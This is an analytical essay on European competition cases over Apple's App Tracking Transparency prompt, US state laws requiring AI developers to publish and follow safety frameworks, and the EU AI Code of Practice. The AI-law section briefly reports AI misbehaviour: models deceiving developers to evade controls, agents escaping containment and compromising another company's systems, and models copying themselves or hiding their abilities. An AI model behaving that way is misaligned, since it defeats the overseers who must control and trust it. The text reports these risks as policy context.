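Each iPhone has an advertising identifier, a code that lets different companies recognise the same device, much as a third-party cookie does in a browser. Apple introduced it in 2012 with an opt-out setting that few people changed (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining App Tracking Transparency*). App Tracking Transparency (ATT) reversed the default, so an app that wants the identifier must now show an Apple prompt with a short explanation from the developer and two buttons, "Allow" and "Ask App Not to Track". If the user refuses, the app receives a string of zeros instead of the identifier. Advertisers can still choose adverts to suit the app, but they can't use the identifier to match the phone to a profile.

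Apple's definition of tracking covers more than use of the advertising identifier. It includes linking an app's data with data from "other companies' apps, websites, or offline properties" to target or measure advertising, and sharing data with data brokers. A shop therefore needs permission to match its customers' scrambled email addresses with another company's list. Apple also bans fingerprinting, even if the user agrees to tracking, and apps may not reward people for agreeing or withhold features from those who refuse. iOS automatically zeroes the identifier when a user refuses, but Apple has to catch developers who break the other rules.

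The definition leaves out data that a company combines within its own business. Apple can use data from its own services to choose adverts in the App Store, News and Stocks, and Google and Meta can use what people do in Google's and Meta's own apps. The publisher of a single recipe app has little data of its own, so it relies on exchanging data with other companies, which Apple restricts. Small advertising companies had made the same complaint about Do Not Track, but they could at least argue about that standard's definition in a W3C working group.

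Apple also supplies the system that measures adverts when users refuse tracking. It confirms that an advert led to an app install without identifying the device, but its reports arrive late and contain little detail. Apple's own advertising business announced only in April 2025 that it would register with the latest version of the system.

### What users saw

Suppose a man in Munich installed a free recipe app in 2024. The publisher first used its consent software to ask whether the app could use his data for advertising, as European data protection law requires. He agreed. The publisher then showed a page explaining why it needed the data, because Apple's window, which came next, had room for only a sentence or two. Apple's window displayed a warning hand symbol and a question about tracking. If he refused there, the app did not get the identifier, even though he had already agreed to the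 publisher's request.

Apple did not ask users about its own personalised adverts until September 2021. It then needed only one window, shown when a user opened the App Store. In it, Apple asked about "personalised ads" and gave more space to their advantages. It put the refusal at the bottom of this window but at the top of the one in other companies' apps. Tsai (2026), in *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany*, quotes the technology writer Nick Heer, who called the order of the buttons "particularly damning".

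Some difference between the windows is defensible, because sharing data among many companies exposes a person to a greater risk of leaks and misuse than one company using its own records. A stronger warning may therefore be accurate, but the order of the buttons gives the user no information about this risk.

### The French fine

Associations of publishers, advertisers and advertising companies complained to the Autorité de la concurrence, the French competition authority, in October 2020, six months before ATT took effect, and asked for emergency measures. The authority refused to impose the measures in March 2021 because a preliminary examination had not shown that the prompt would be abusive, but it continued to investigate (Autorité de la concurrence, 2021).

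The Autorité de la concurrence announced the fine on 31 March 2025. It found that Apple had abused its dominant position in the distribution of iPhone and iPad apps from 26 April 2021 to 25 July 2023 (*Targeted advertising*). The authority did not object to the aim of ATT and accepted that Apple may protect privacy more strictly than the law does, but it found Apple's method neither necessary nor proportionate.

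Consent given through Apple's window was not valid under French data protection law, so publishers still had to show a second window through their own software. Users therefore had to refuse tracking only once but agree to it twice, while Apple asked for consent only once for its own adverts. The Autorité de la concurrence found that small publishers suffered most because they had too little data of their own to fall back on. It held that Apple had imposed unfair trading conditions that were not objective or transparent, and had applied them in a discriminatory way.

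The French data protection regulator, the CNIL, supported this reasoning. Without that support, Apple could have argued that a competition authority was weakening privacy to help advertisers. The CNIL gave two opinions in the case. It called the double request "an unnecessary and artificial complexity" and advised that, with a few changes, Apple's window could also collect the consent that the law requires, while refusing would remain as easy as accepting. The CNIL had also fined Apple in December 2022 for failing to ask for users' consent for its own advertising, and France's highest administrative court upheld that fine in October 2025.

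The competition fine was less than 0.1% of Apple's annual revenue. The authority also ordered Apple to publish a summary of the decision on its own website for seven days, and announced no other measures. By September 2025 Apple had changed nothing, according to *Apple ATT* (2026), a statement by four of the industry associations that oppose ATT (Alliance Digitale, GESTE, SRI and UDECAM).

These associations asked a Paris court to suspend ATT, but the court refused on 20 January 2026, as MLex's *Apple avoids temporary French suspension of App Tracking Transparency system* (2026) also reports. According to the associations, the judge was not satisfied that ATT still existed in the form the authority had condemned. The authority's decision covered conduct only up to July 2023, which may have made this harder to prove. Apple's appeal against the fine was still pending at the time and appears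 not to have been decided since.

### The Italian fine

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, opened its investigation in May 2023, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Italy fines Apple €98.6 million over App Tracking Transparency practices*. The AGCM announced a fine of €98,635,416.67 on 22 December 2025. Like the French authority, it consulted the national data protection regulator and objected to users being asked for consent twice.

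The two authorities gave different weight to how Apple treated itself. The French decision relied partly on the contrast between Apple's single request and the two required of publishers. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority fines Apple over 98 million euro for abuse* (2025) bases the infringement on Apple's conduct toward its commercial partners. AGCM found that Apple held a "super-dominant" position over app developers, imposed the terms on them unilaterally and harmed their business by restricting data they needed to sell advertising. It found the terms disproportionate because Apple could have protected users equally well by letting developers obtain consent in one step.

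On this reasoning, showing ATT's window in Apple's own apps too would not have spared it the fine, because developers would still have had to ask twice. TechCentral.ie's *Italy fines Apple nearly €100m over app privacy feature* (2025) reports that Apple said it would appeal.

### The German settlement

The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, opened its case in June 2022 and sent Apple its preliminary findings in February 2025. It could rely on a German law for very large digital companies as well as the EU's general ban on abusing a dominant position. PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) reports that the authority objected to the double request and to the design of the windows, which in its preliminary view steered people towards refusing other companies' requests and accepting Apple's. It cited the hand symbol, the word "tracking",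 partly ambiguous descriptions, the unequal space for explaining benefits and the order of the buttons.

Apple rejected these findings but offered commitments, which the authority made binding on 13 August 2026 and announced four days later. Apple had to remove the hand symbol and the word "tracking", and make the wording and button order of the two windows more similar. Publishers can now use up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data and add a button that opens a page of further details.

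Publishers can also choose how to handle the double request. A publisher may put everything that data protection law requires into Apple's window and ask once. It may keep its own window and have Apple's window show that the user has already agreed, but if the user refuses in the publisher's window, Apple's may not appear at all. Or it may keep showing two unconnected windows. An independent trustee will supervise the commitments for seven years and mediate disputes between Apple and publishers.

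The authority closed the case without formally finding an infringement. Such a finding would have helped publishers who wanted to sue for damages. ZAW's *Apple must amend ATTF rules* (2026), a statement from one of the six industry associations that had complained, still presents the outcome as proof that Apple broke the law, but adds that the commitments fall short.

Apple released the new window with iOS 27.2 on 26 October 2026, well within its four-month deadline. *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one* (Rijo, 2026) describes Apple's sample, in which the app asks to "link your app activity with data from other companies' apps, websites" and warns that it may share information with data brokers. The buttons read "Allow" and "Reject". Apps in the EU may now ask again a year after the user's last answer, even if the user refused, unless the user has switched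 off all such requests.

Apple told developers that the new version would be the only one available in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania, and would be optional in the rest of the EU. It cited agreements with "select European competition authorities" without naming them. The Polish and Romanian authorities had both opened cases, so Apple has probably reached an arrangement with them too, but the terms are unclear. The four French associations also mentioned a case in Brazil.

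Apple has not changed its definition of tracking, so apps must ask permission in the same situations as before, and companies that combine only their own data still don't need to show the ATT prompt.

Some critics think the settlement helps advertisers at users' expense. Reuter (2026), in *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design*, a commentary on a German digital-rights site, argues that the authority has weakened a warning that worked. A publisher with 4,000 characters can hide the important sentence, and yearly requests may wear people down. Andreas Mundt, the authority's president, responded to the general concern by saying that "it is expressly not our aim" to produce the highest possible consent rates. The sample window partly supports Mundt, because "Reject" is clearer than "Ask App Not to Track" and the mention of data brokers is unlikely to reassure users. But the CNIL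 had described the necessary change as marginal, and a window with 4,000 characters and a second page is a much bigger change.

### Apple's defence

Apple says that ATT gives users more privacy than the law requires, and that its own advertising needs no ATT prompt because it never uses the advertising identifier or combines data across companies. *iOS 27.2 lets developers use an alternative App Tracking Transparency prompt* (Mendes, 2026) notes that Apple has always denied treating other developers unfairly. German data protection authorities welcomed ATT as a matter of policy, since not all publishers fully obey the law, but did not consider it legally necessary.

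In October 2025 Apple said that intense lobbying in Germany, Italy and elsewhere "may force us to withdraw this feature" in Europe, according to *Apple Warns App Tracking Transparency Could Be Disabled in Europe* (2025). Regulators had reason to worry, because no law requires Apple to offer ATT. Apple accepted the German changes ten months later and kept the feature, so the threat was probably a bargaining position.

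Apple also had a commercial reason to prefer apps that charge their users. It often takes a commission on those payments but generally gets no share of a publisher's advertising revenue. If ATT made advertising less profitable, some publishers might start charging instead. The best evidence on this favours Apple. PPC Land cites a four-year study by the economist Reinhold Kesler, which found that ATT raised the share of apps with an upfront price by 0.071 percentage points compared with Google's app store, or about seven apps in every 10,000. However, that figure does not cover subscriptions and in-app purchases, which also earn Apple money.

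### Effects on tracking and revenue

Most people refused tracking at first. Early estimates put the share who agreed at 11% to 15%, and Rijo cites an estimate by Kraft and colleagues that the share of US users whom advertisers could track fell from 72.6% to 17.9%. The measurement company Adjust reported an average opt-in rate of 38% in early 2026, up from 35% a year earlier. These rates may not be comparable, because some are shares of everyone with an iPhone and others are shares of only the people who saw the prompt.

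Refusing permission doesn't stop all tracking. In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared versions of 1,759 apps from before and after the change. ATT prevented apps from collecting the identifier without permission, but the newer versions contained roughly as many tracking libraries, the ready-made code that sends data to advertising and analytics companies. Some apps also used fingerprinting to create a shared substitute identifier, in breach of Apple's rules. ATT made tracking harder, especially for small data brokers, but people gained less privacy than the drop in trackable users suggests.

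The effect on advertising revenue is less certain. In February 2022 Meta's finance chief estimated that Apple's changes would cost the company about $10 billion that year. Meta had an interest in a high figure and could not cleanly separate the effect of ATT from other influences on its business. The Next Web's *Apple bows to Germany and rewrites its tracking-consent rules* similarly puts the losses of ad-funded apps in the billions. The French authority found definite harm to publishers but gave no total in its announcement.

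Apple's gain is even harder to establish. The French associations point out that Apple recently told the European Commission that its advertising service had passed the size thresholds in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large platforms. This fits their theory, but Apple was adding new places for adverts during the same years, and its advertising business might have grown quickly without ATT.

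### Proportionality and equal treatment

Taken together, the European cases allow a dominant company to set a privacy rule stricter than the law if the rule is proportionate and applies equally to the company itself. The cases differ in how much weight they give each condition. Proportionality was the deciding issue in the Italian case, while Mundt said that under the German law Apple's additional rules must "not treat its own offerings better than those of its competitors".

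Judging proportionality means looking for a less burdensome design that would protect people equally well. The CNIL identified one when it advised that a single window could replace two. A competition authority could hardly have reached this conclusion on its own, because the answer depends on what counts as valid consent under data protection law. The proportionality requirement still lets a company choose a high level of protection, but it limits the burden the company may impose on others to achieve it.

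Equal treatment is harder to apply here because Apple's rule formally treats every company the same. Any company that uses only its own data can skip the ATT prompt, and Apple says it does so. The authorities looked at the results instead. Apple already had a large pool of its own data, most publishers did not, and Apple had decided which uses of data required the prompt.

An authority seeking more equal treatment could have required Apple to show the same warning before combining data from its own services. That would have protected users more, but Google, Meta and every other publisher that owns two apps would have had to do the same. The German settlement made the consent prompts more alike but kept Apple's definition of tracking, which was a modest remedy because the rule's main commercial advantage to Apple lies in that definition.

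The law firm Steptoe's *Conflicting Rules* interprets the Italian decision as a sign that an overzealous privacy rule can expose a dominant company to heavy sanctions. A company might respond by offering less privacy, since it isn't fined for having no such rule. The authorities reduce this risk by condemning particular features of a rule, which a company can fix while keeping the rule.

### Acting before or after launch

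The CMA dealt with Google's Privacy Sandbox before the change took effect, while the other authorities decided their cases years after ATT's launch.

| Authority | Start | Decision | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, Google | January 2021 | February 2022 | 13 months | Commitments |
| France, Apple | October 2020 (complaint) | March 2025 | 4 years 5 months | €150 million fine |
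| Italy, Apple | May 2023 | December 2025 | 2 years 7 months | €98.6 million fine |
| Germany, Apple | June 2022 | August 2026 | 4 years 2 months | Commitments |

The CMA and the Bundeskartellamt both saved time by accepting commitments instead of proving an infringement, yet the Bundeskartellamt took nearly four times as long. Google had more reason than Apple to settle quickly, because it wanted to remove cookies and risked an order to delay. Apple already had its rule in force and lost nothing while the investigations continued. The delay hurt publishers, who did not get the new window until exactly five and a half years after ATT began.

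The form of the remedy seems to have affected the design more than its timing did. Apple left the design unchanged for at least nine months after the French fine, while the German commitments led to a new window in about ten weeks. The fines may still have made Apple more willing to settle and to extend the new window to France and Italy.

Acting late had one clear advantage for users, who kept ATT throughout. Chrome's users never got the cookie blocking that Google had promised, though Google also had financial reasons to keep cookies, so the difference can't all be due to timing. But if the French authority had suspended ATT in 2021, as the associations wanted, millions of people might have waited years for the option to refuse tracking, which most of them used.

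The authority could instead have let ATT start on time and asked Apple to fix the double request. It knew the basic design by then, and the CNIL had described a workable solution by 2022. Evidence on opt-in rates and lost revenue came only after launch, but the authority didn't need it to see that publishers would have to ask the same person twice.

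## Developers' own safety frameworks in US state law

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A safety framework is a company's written policy on which AI capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The developer writes the framework, tests its own models against it and can rewrite it. The laws make the framework enforceable, but they don't set a level of safety that models must meet. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

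### From company policy to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic released the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from "low" to "critical" in four areas of risk. In May 2024 Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, which listed "critical capability levels" at which a model might cause severe harm without extra protection.

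Governments then encouraged other companies to do the same. At an AI summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies, including these three, signed voluntary commitments. They promised to publish a framework, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise a company that broke its commitments. But the commitments probably helped spread the practice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

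In 2025 California's legislators wrote in the findings of a bill, SB 53, that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all developers were giving the public enough consistent information. The bill therefore required something the leading companies said they were already doing.

### How SB 53 works

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024 but signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law covers "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including any later fine-tuning. The full duties apply only to developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company that trains such a model must publish a short report about it, report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. These lighter duties largely avoid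 a fixed cost that only the biggest firms can afford.

*California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten topics, including the developer's danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside testers, and the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require it to involve any.

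The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
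- by evading the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some serious harms. A $2 billion cyberattack may fall outside the definition if a hacker closely directs the model carrying it out, because a human is supervising the model.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. The law also covers actual catastrophic harm, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens during a test designed to provoke it.

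SB 53's reporting requirement is narrow. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and compromised another company's live systems. If nobody was hurt, SB 53 would have required a report only if the agents' behaviour met the law's conditions on deception.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. For a company large enough to be subject to all of the law's requirements, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. That version also required developers to publish risk assessments of models they used only internally, while the final law lets them send confidential summaries to the state. Amendments also limited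 certain categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to another analysis, by the California State Assembly.

### What the developer chooses

| Subject | What SB 53 fixes | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | The definition of catastrophic risk | The capabilities that trigger action |
| Testing | A published summary of assessments and results | The tests, and whether outsiders take part |
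| Safeguards | A description of the developer's approach | Which safeguards to use, and how strong they must be |
| Release | A review of risks as part of the decision | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Revision | Publication and a justification within 30 days | The content of the change |

A developer can be fined for a release that could have been legal under a weaker framework. Suppose two developers each find that a new model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, and both release their models before the safeguards are ready. The first had promised never to release such a model until outside experts had tried and failed to break its safeguards, so it has broken its own framework and can be fined. The second had promised only that its managers would weigh the risks against the benefits, so it can release an equally dangerous model and still comply with the law.

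This gives developers a reason to promise less. California's Do Not Track law had a similar weakness, since a website could comply by disclosing that it ignored the signal. SB 53 is stronger because it requires developers to address all ten topics and bars them from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though they can still address a topic badly.

Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the document that the law covers. Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" for SB 53 in December 2025 and still calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "a voluntary framework". OpenAI (2026) announced its own legal document in May and said the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. California may find it hard to penalise a company for breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary document,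 unless the company has also misled the public. But a company that faced a fine for every missed goal might stop publishing ambitious ones.

The framework a developer writes to comply with the law can also be broader than its voluntary one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had removed from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier. OpenAI wrote the new document partly for the EU's code of practice, so it couldn't choose all the risks itself.

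### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature originally went further than California's. In June 2025 it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts could have applied that test regardless of what a company's framework said. But Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026.

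The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced the prohibition with California's model of publishing and following a framework. It is stricter than California's law in that developers must describe their approach "in detail", report incidents within 72 hours and pay for a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office can write regulations, so New York may eventually specify more of what a framework must contain.

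Illinois added an audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) calls the requirement a significant step beyond the other two states. Audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
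| Normal deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

The engrossed version of the Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has useful protections against an auditor who favors the developer. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, payment cannot depend on the result, and the auditor can see material that the developer has redacted from its public documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. However, the auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, not whether the developer's thresholds are sensible, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework would probably pass.

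OpenAI supports this approach. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, writes that states should pass laws that "mirror one another" until there is a national standard. He includes independent audits among the essential elements but argues that states should leave highly technical reviews to the federal government. Until Congress acts, Lehane's advice would leave nobody with the power to reject an inadequate framework, although matching laws would be easier to follow than fifty different ones.

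### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

Anthropic's revisions began with small lapses. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing, which was reasonable but relaxed a deadline the company had missed. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to a new model, Claude Opus 4, so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. The company called the change minor and released the model under the narrowed standard eight days later.

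Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The biggest change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a company couldn't meet some of the strictest requirements alone. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a separate section of industry-wide recommendations and an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors.

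Anthropic's argument about acting alone has some merit, because a pause by one company does little good if less careful rivals carry on. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and the promise was most valuable when keeping it would hurt the company's business. The rewrite is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment not to develop a model whose risks a company can't keep within its limits.

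The same rewrite made Anthropic more open. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its deployed models. In March 2026 it published a policy that gave employees more ways to report violations. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

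OpenAI made the main revision to its safety framework in April 2025. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI presented this as a sharper focus on the most important risks. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company added categories for models that might copy themselves or hide their abilities. OpenAI also stopped testing for persuasion, in which its recent models had already reached "medium" risk, and said it would instead address it through its terms of service and by monitoring use.

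Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had loosened two rules on release. OpenAI would consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". This change was smaller than it sounds, because the old rule applied to a model's score after safeguards, and the new framework rates its capabilities before them. The more serious change was that OpenAI might relax its requirements if a rival had already released a similarly dangerous model. Although OpenAI promised to announce any such decision and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, a careless competitor could now lower OpenAI's standard.

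### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

AI models now do part of the work of building their successors. If this makes progress much faster, a developer may have new capabilities before it has safeguards for them. Anthropic's policy therefore includes a threshold for AI research. Version 3.0 described this threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year.

Readers could interpret this as doubling either researchers' productivity or the overall pace of progress. If an experiment takes four days of a researcher's work and six days of computing, using AI to double the researcher's productivity shortens it from ten days to eight, which speeds up progress by only 25%. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified, with no committee or court involved, that it meant the overall pace, and said this didn't significantly change the policy. That reading fits the original wording better,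 but it also sets a threshold that takes longer to reach.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered automated research. METR, a non-profit evaluator with access to the company's internal data, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the "early warning threshold" and concluded that the report had understated the acceleration.

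METR also published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate.

METR's figure doesn't show whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. If AI was already improving faster in 2024 and 2025 than it had on average since 2018, then doubling that pace would more than meet the definition. But models may improve faster on well-specified tasks than they do overall.

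As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the explanation that this was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which said that the model itself did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so securities law may have done more than SB 53 to prompt this admission.

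Under the policy, crossing the threshold did not automatically require a pause, though Anthropic may pause when it thinks it should. In October, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the company would write a separate policy on the speed of development. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which has a section on Anthropic's "voluntary actions". The pause is a substantial step for a company that makes its money by selling access to its models, but it does not cover research, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

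### How outsiders grade the frameworks

In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises itself to manage them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or named a capability at which they would pause development.

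A low score partly reflects the choice of criteria. Nuclear engineers can quantify acceptable risk because they have decades of failure data, which AI developers lack. A more damaging result is that a company could have scored 52% by combining the best practices already in the 12 frameworks. Developers can't easily call those practices impossible when a competitor has adopted them.

Coggins and colleagues (2025) argue that OpenAI's revised framework "does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices". They sorted its provisions by whether they demand, encourage, allow or refuse an action. They found that the framework calls for evaluation of only a small minority of known AI risks and lets OpenAI's chief executive release models with even more dangerous capabilities than it normally permits. They studied only the text, so their findings don't show what safeguards OpenAI actually uses, which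 may be considerable. But only the text can bind the company if its management or finances change.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review, was more favorable about the structure. It praised OpenAI for addressing the risk that a model might act against the company during internal use. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

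Barkett and colleagues object to the same company defining the policy, running the tests and enforcing the result. They compare this to the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, where Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the regulator before two fatal crashes. The comparison identifies a real weakness, but all three historical cases they studied ended in disaster. As they acknowledge, such cases can show how an organisation drifts towards failure, but not how often this happens.

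### The case for flexible frameworks, and enforcement so far

The main argument for leaving thresholds to developers is that nobody yet knows where to put them. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out one of its research thresholds required judgements "more subjective than we would like". If a legislature had copied the best tests of 2023 into law, it would now be enforcing tests that every leading model passes or that measure the wrong thing. California's legislators were unsure even about their own definitions, and told a state agency to recommend updates every year. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare companies, as SaferAI did, and give legislators tested material to use in stricter rules later.

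This is a good argument against fixing detailed thresholds in a statute. It is weaker against a general duty like the one New York removed, because courts can apply an "unreasonable risk" test to new technology even if the test's wording stays the same. It also isn't a reason to keep auditors from commenting on whether a framework is adequate.

The other argument is that a published promise matters once the state can enforce it. An early dispute suggests that enforcement may be hard. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex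 could not. OpenAI was interpreting its own document, whereas the boiler subcommittee at least had to answer to a larger society when it interpreted its code.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state's first annual summaries of incident reports and whistleblower complaints are due from January 2027. Both will be anonymised, so the public may not learn which companies they concern.

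## The EU's Code of Practice and its AI standards

The US state laws make each large developer follow a framework it wrote itself. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes duties directly, but states many of them in general terms and leaves the technical detail to documents that companies help write. A Code of Practice covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Harmonised standards are meant to cover high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 and has been able to fine model developers since August 2026. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, largely because the standards missed their deadlines and companies had none to follow.

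### What a company gains by following them

The Code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are mandatory under the Act. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

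A developer that signs the Code can use it to show that it meets these duties. Other developers must find another way to convince the Commission that they comply. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

Harmonised standards offer a stronger benefit, called the presumption of conformity. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, could organise its quality controls according to EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for AI. Once the Act's high-risk duties apply, regulators would have to presume that the firm meets the requirement for a quality management system unless they can prove otherwise. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so the firm would still have to show that its data, accuracy and human oversight are good enough.

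The Act relies mainly on companies to assess themselves before a product goes on sale, and requires an outside assessment only in limited circumstances (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). For some biometric systems, such as face recognition, a maker that follows harmonised standards can avoid an outside assessment that it would otherwise need.

### Who drafted the Code

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, began the drafting in September 2024. It appointed independent experts to lead four working groups. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert chaired the group on transparency and copyright, and Matthias Samwald chaired the group on assessing risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on company governance. More than a thousand stakeholders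 from industry, universities and civil society took part over nine months.

The chairs wrote the text, so no developer controlled it the way M&M's vice president controlled the boiler inquiry. But the AI Office invited model developers to separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings. The Act encouraged this difference. It allows the AI Office to invite all model developers to help draw up a code, while civil society groups, academics and others may "support the process".

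Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, objected to these workshops in 2025. Near the end of the drafting, critics also complained that several leading US developers had privileged access and too much influence over the final text. Gardhouse and colleagues report this complaint, but they cite an article that one of them, Oueslati, co-wrote, so it is not independent confirmation.

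The case for the workshops is that the chairs needed to know which tests a developer could run before a release, how long those tests took and what they might reveal to an attacker, and few people outside the companies knew this. The Code would also have achieved little if the leading developers had refused to sign it. The companies had a reason to cooperate, because the Commission could have written binding rules itself if no adequate code had been ready by August 2025.

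Neither argument explains why the companies needed to meet the chairs separately on subjects such as copyright and discrimination, where authors and the people affected had just as much relevant knowledge.

### What changed between the drafts

The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Three disputed subjects developed as follows:

| Subject | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
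|---|---|---|---|
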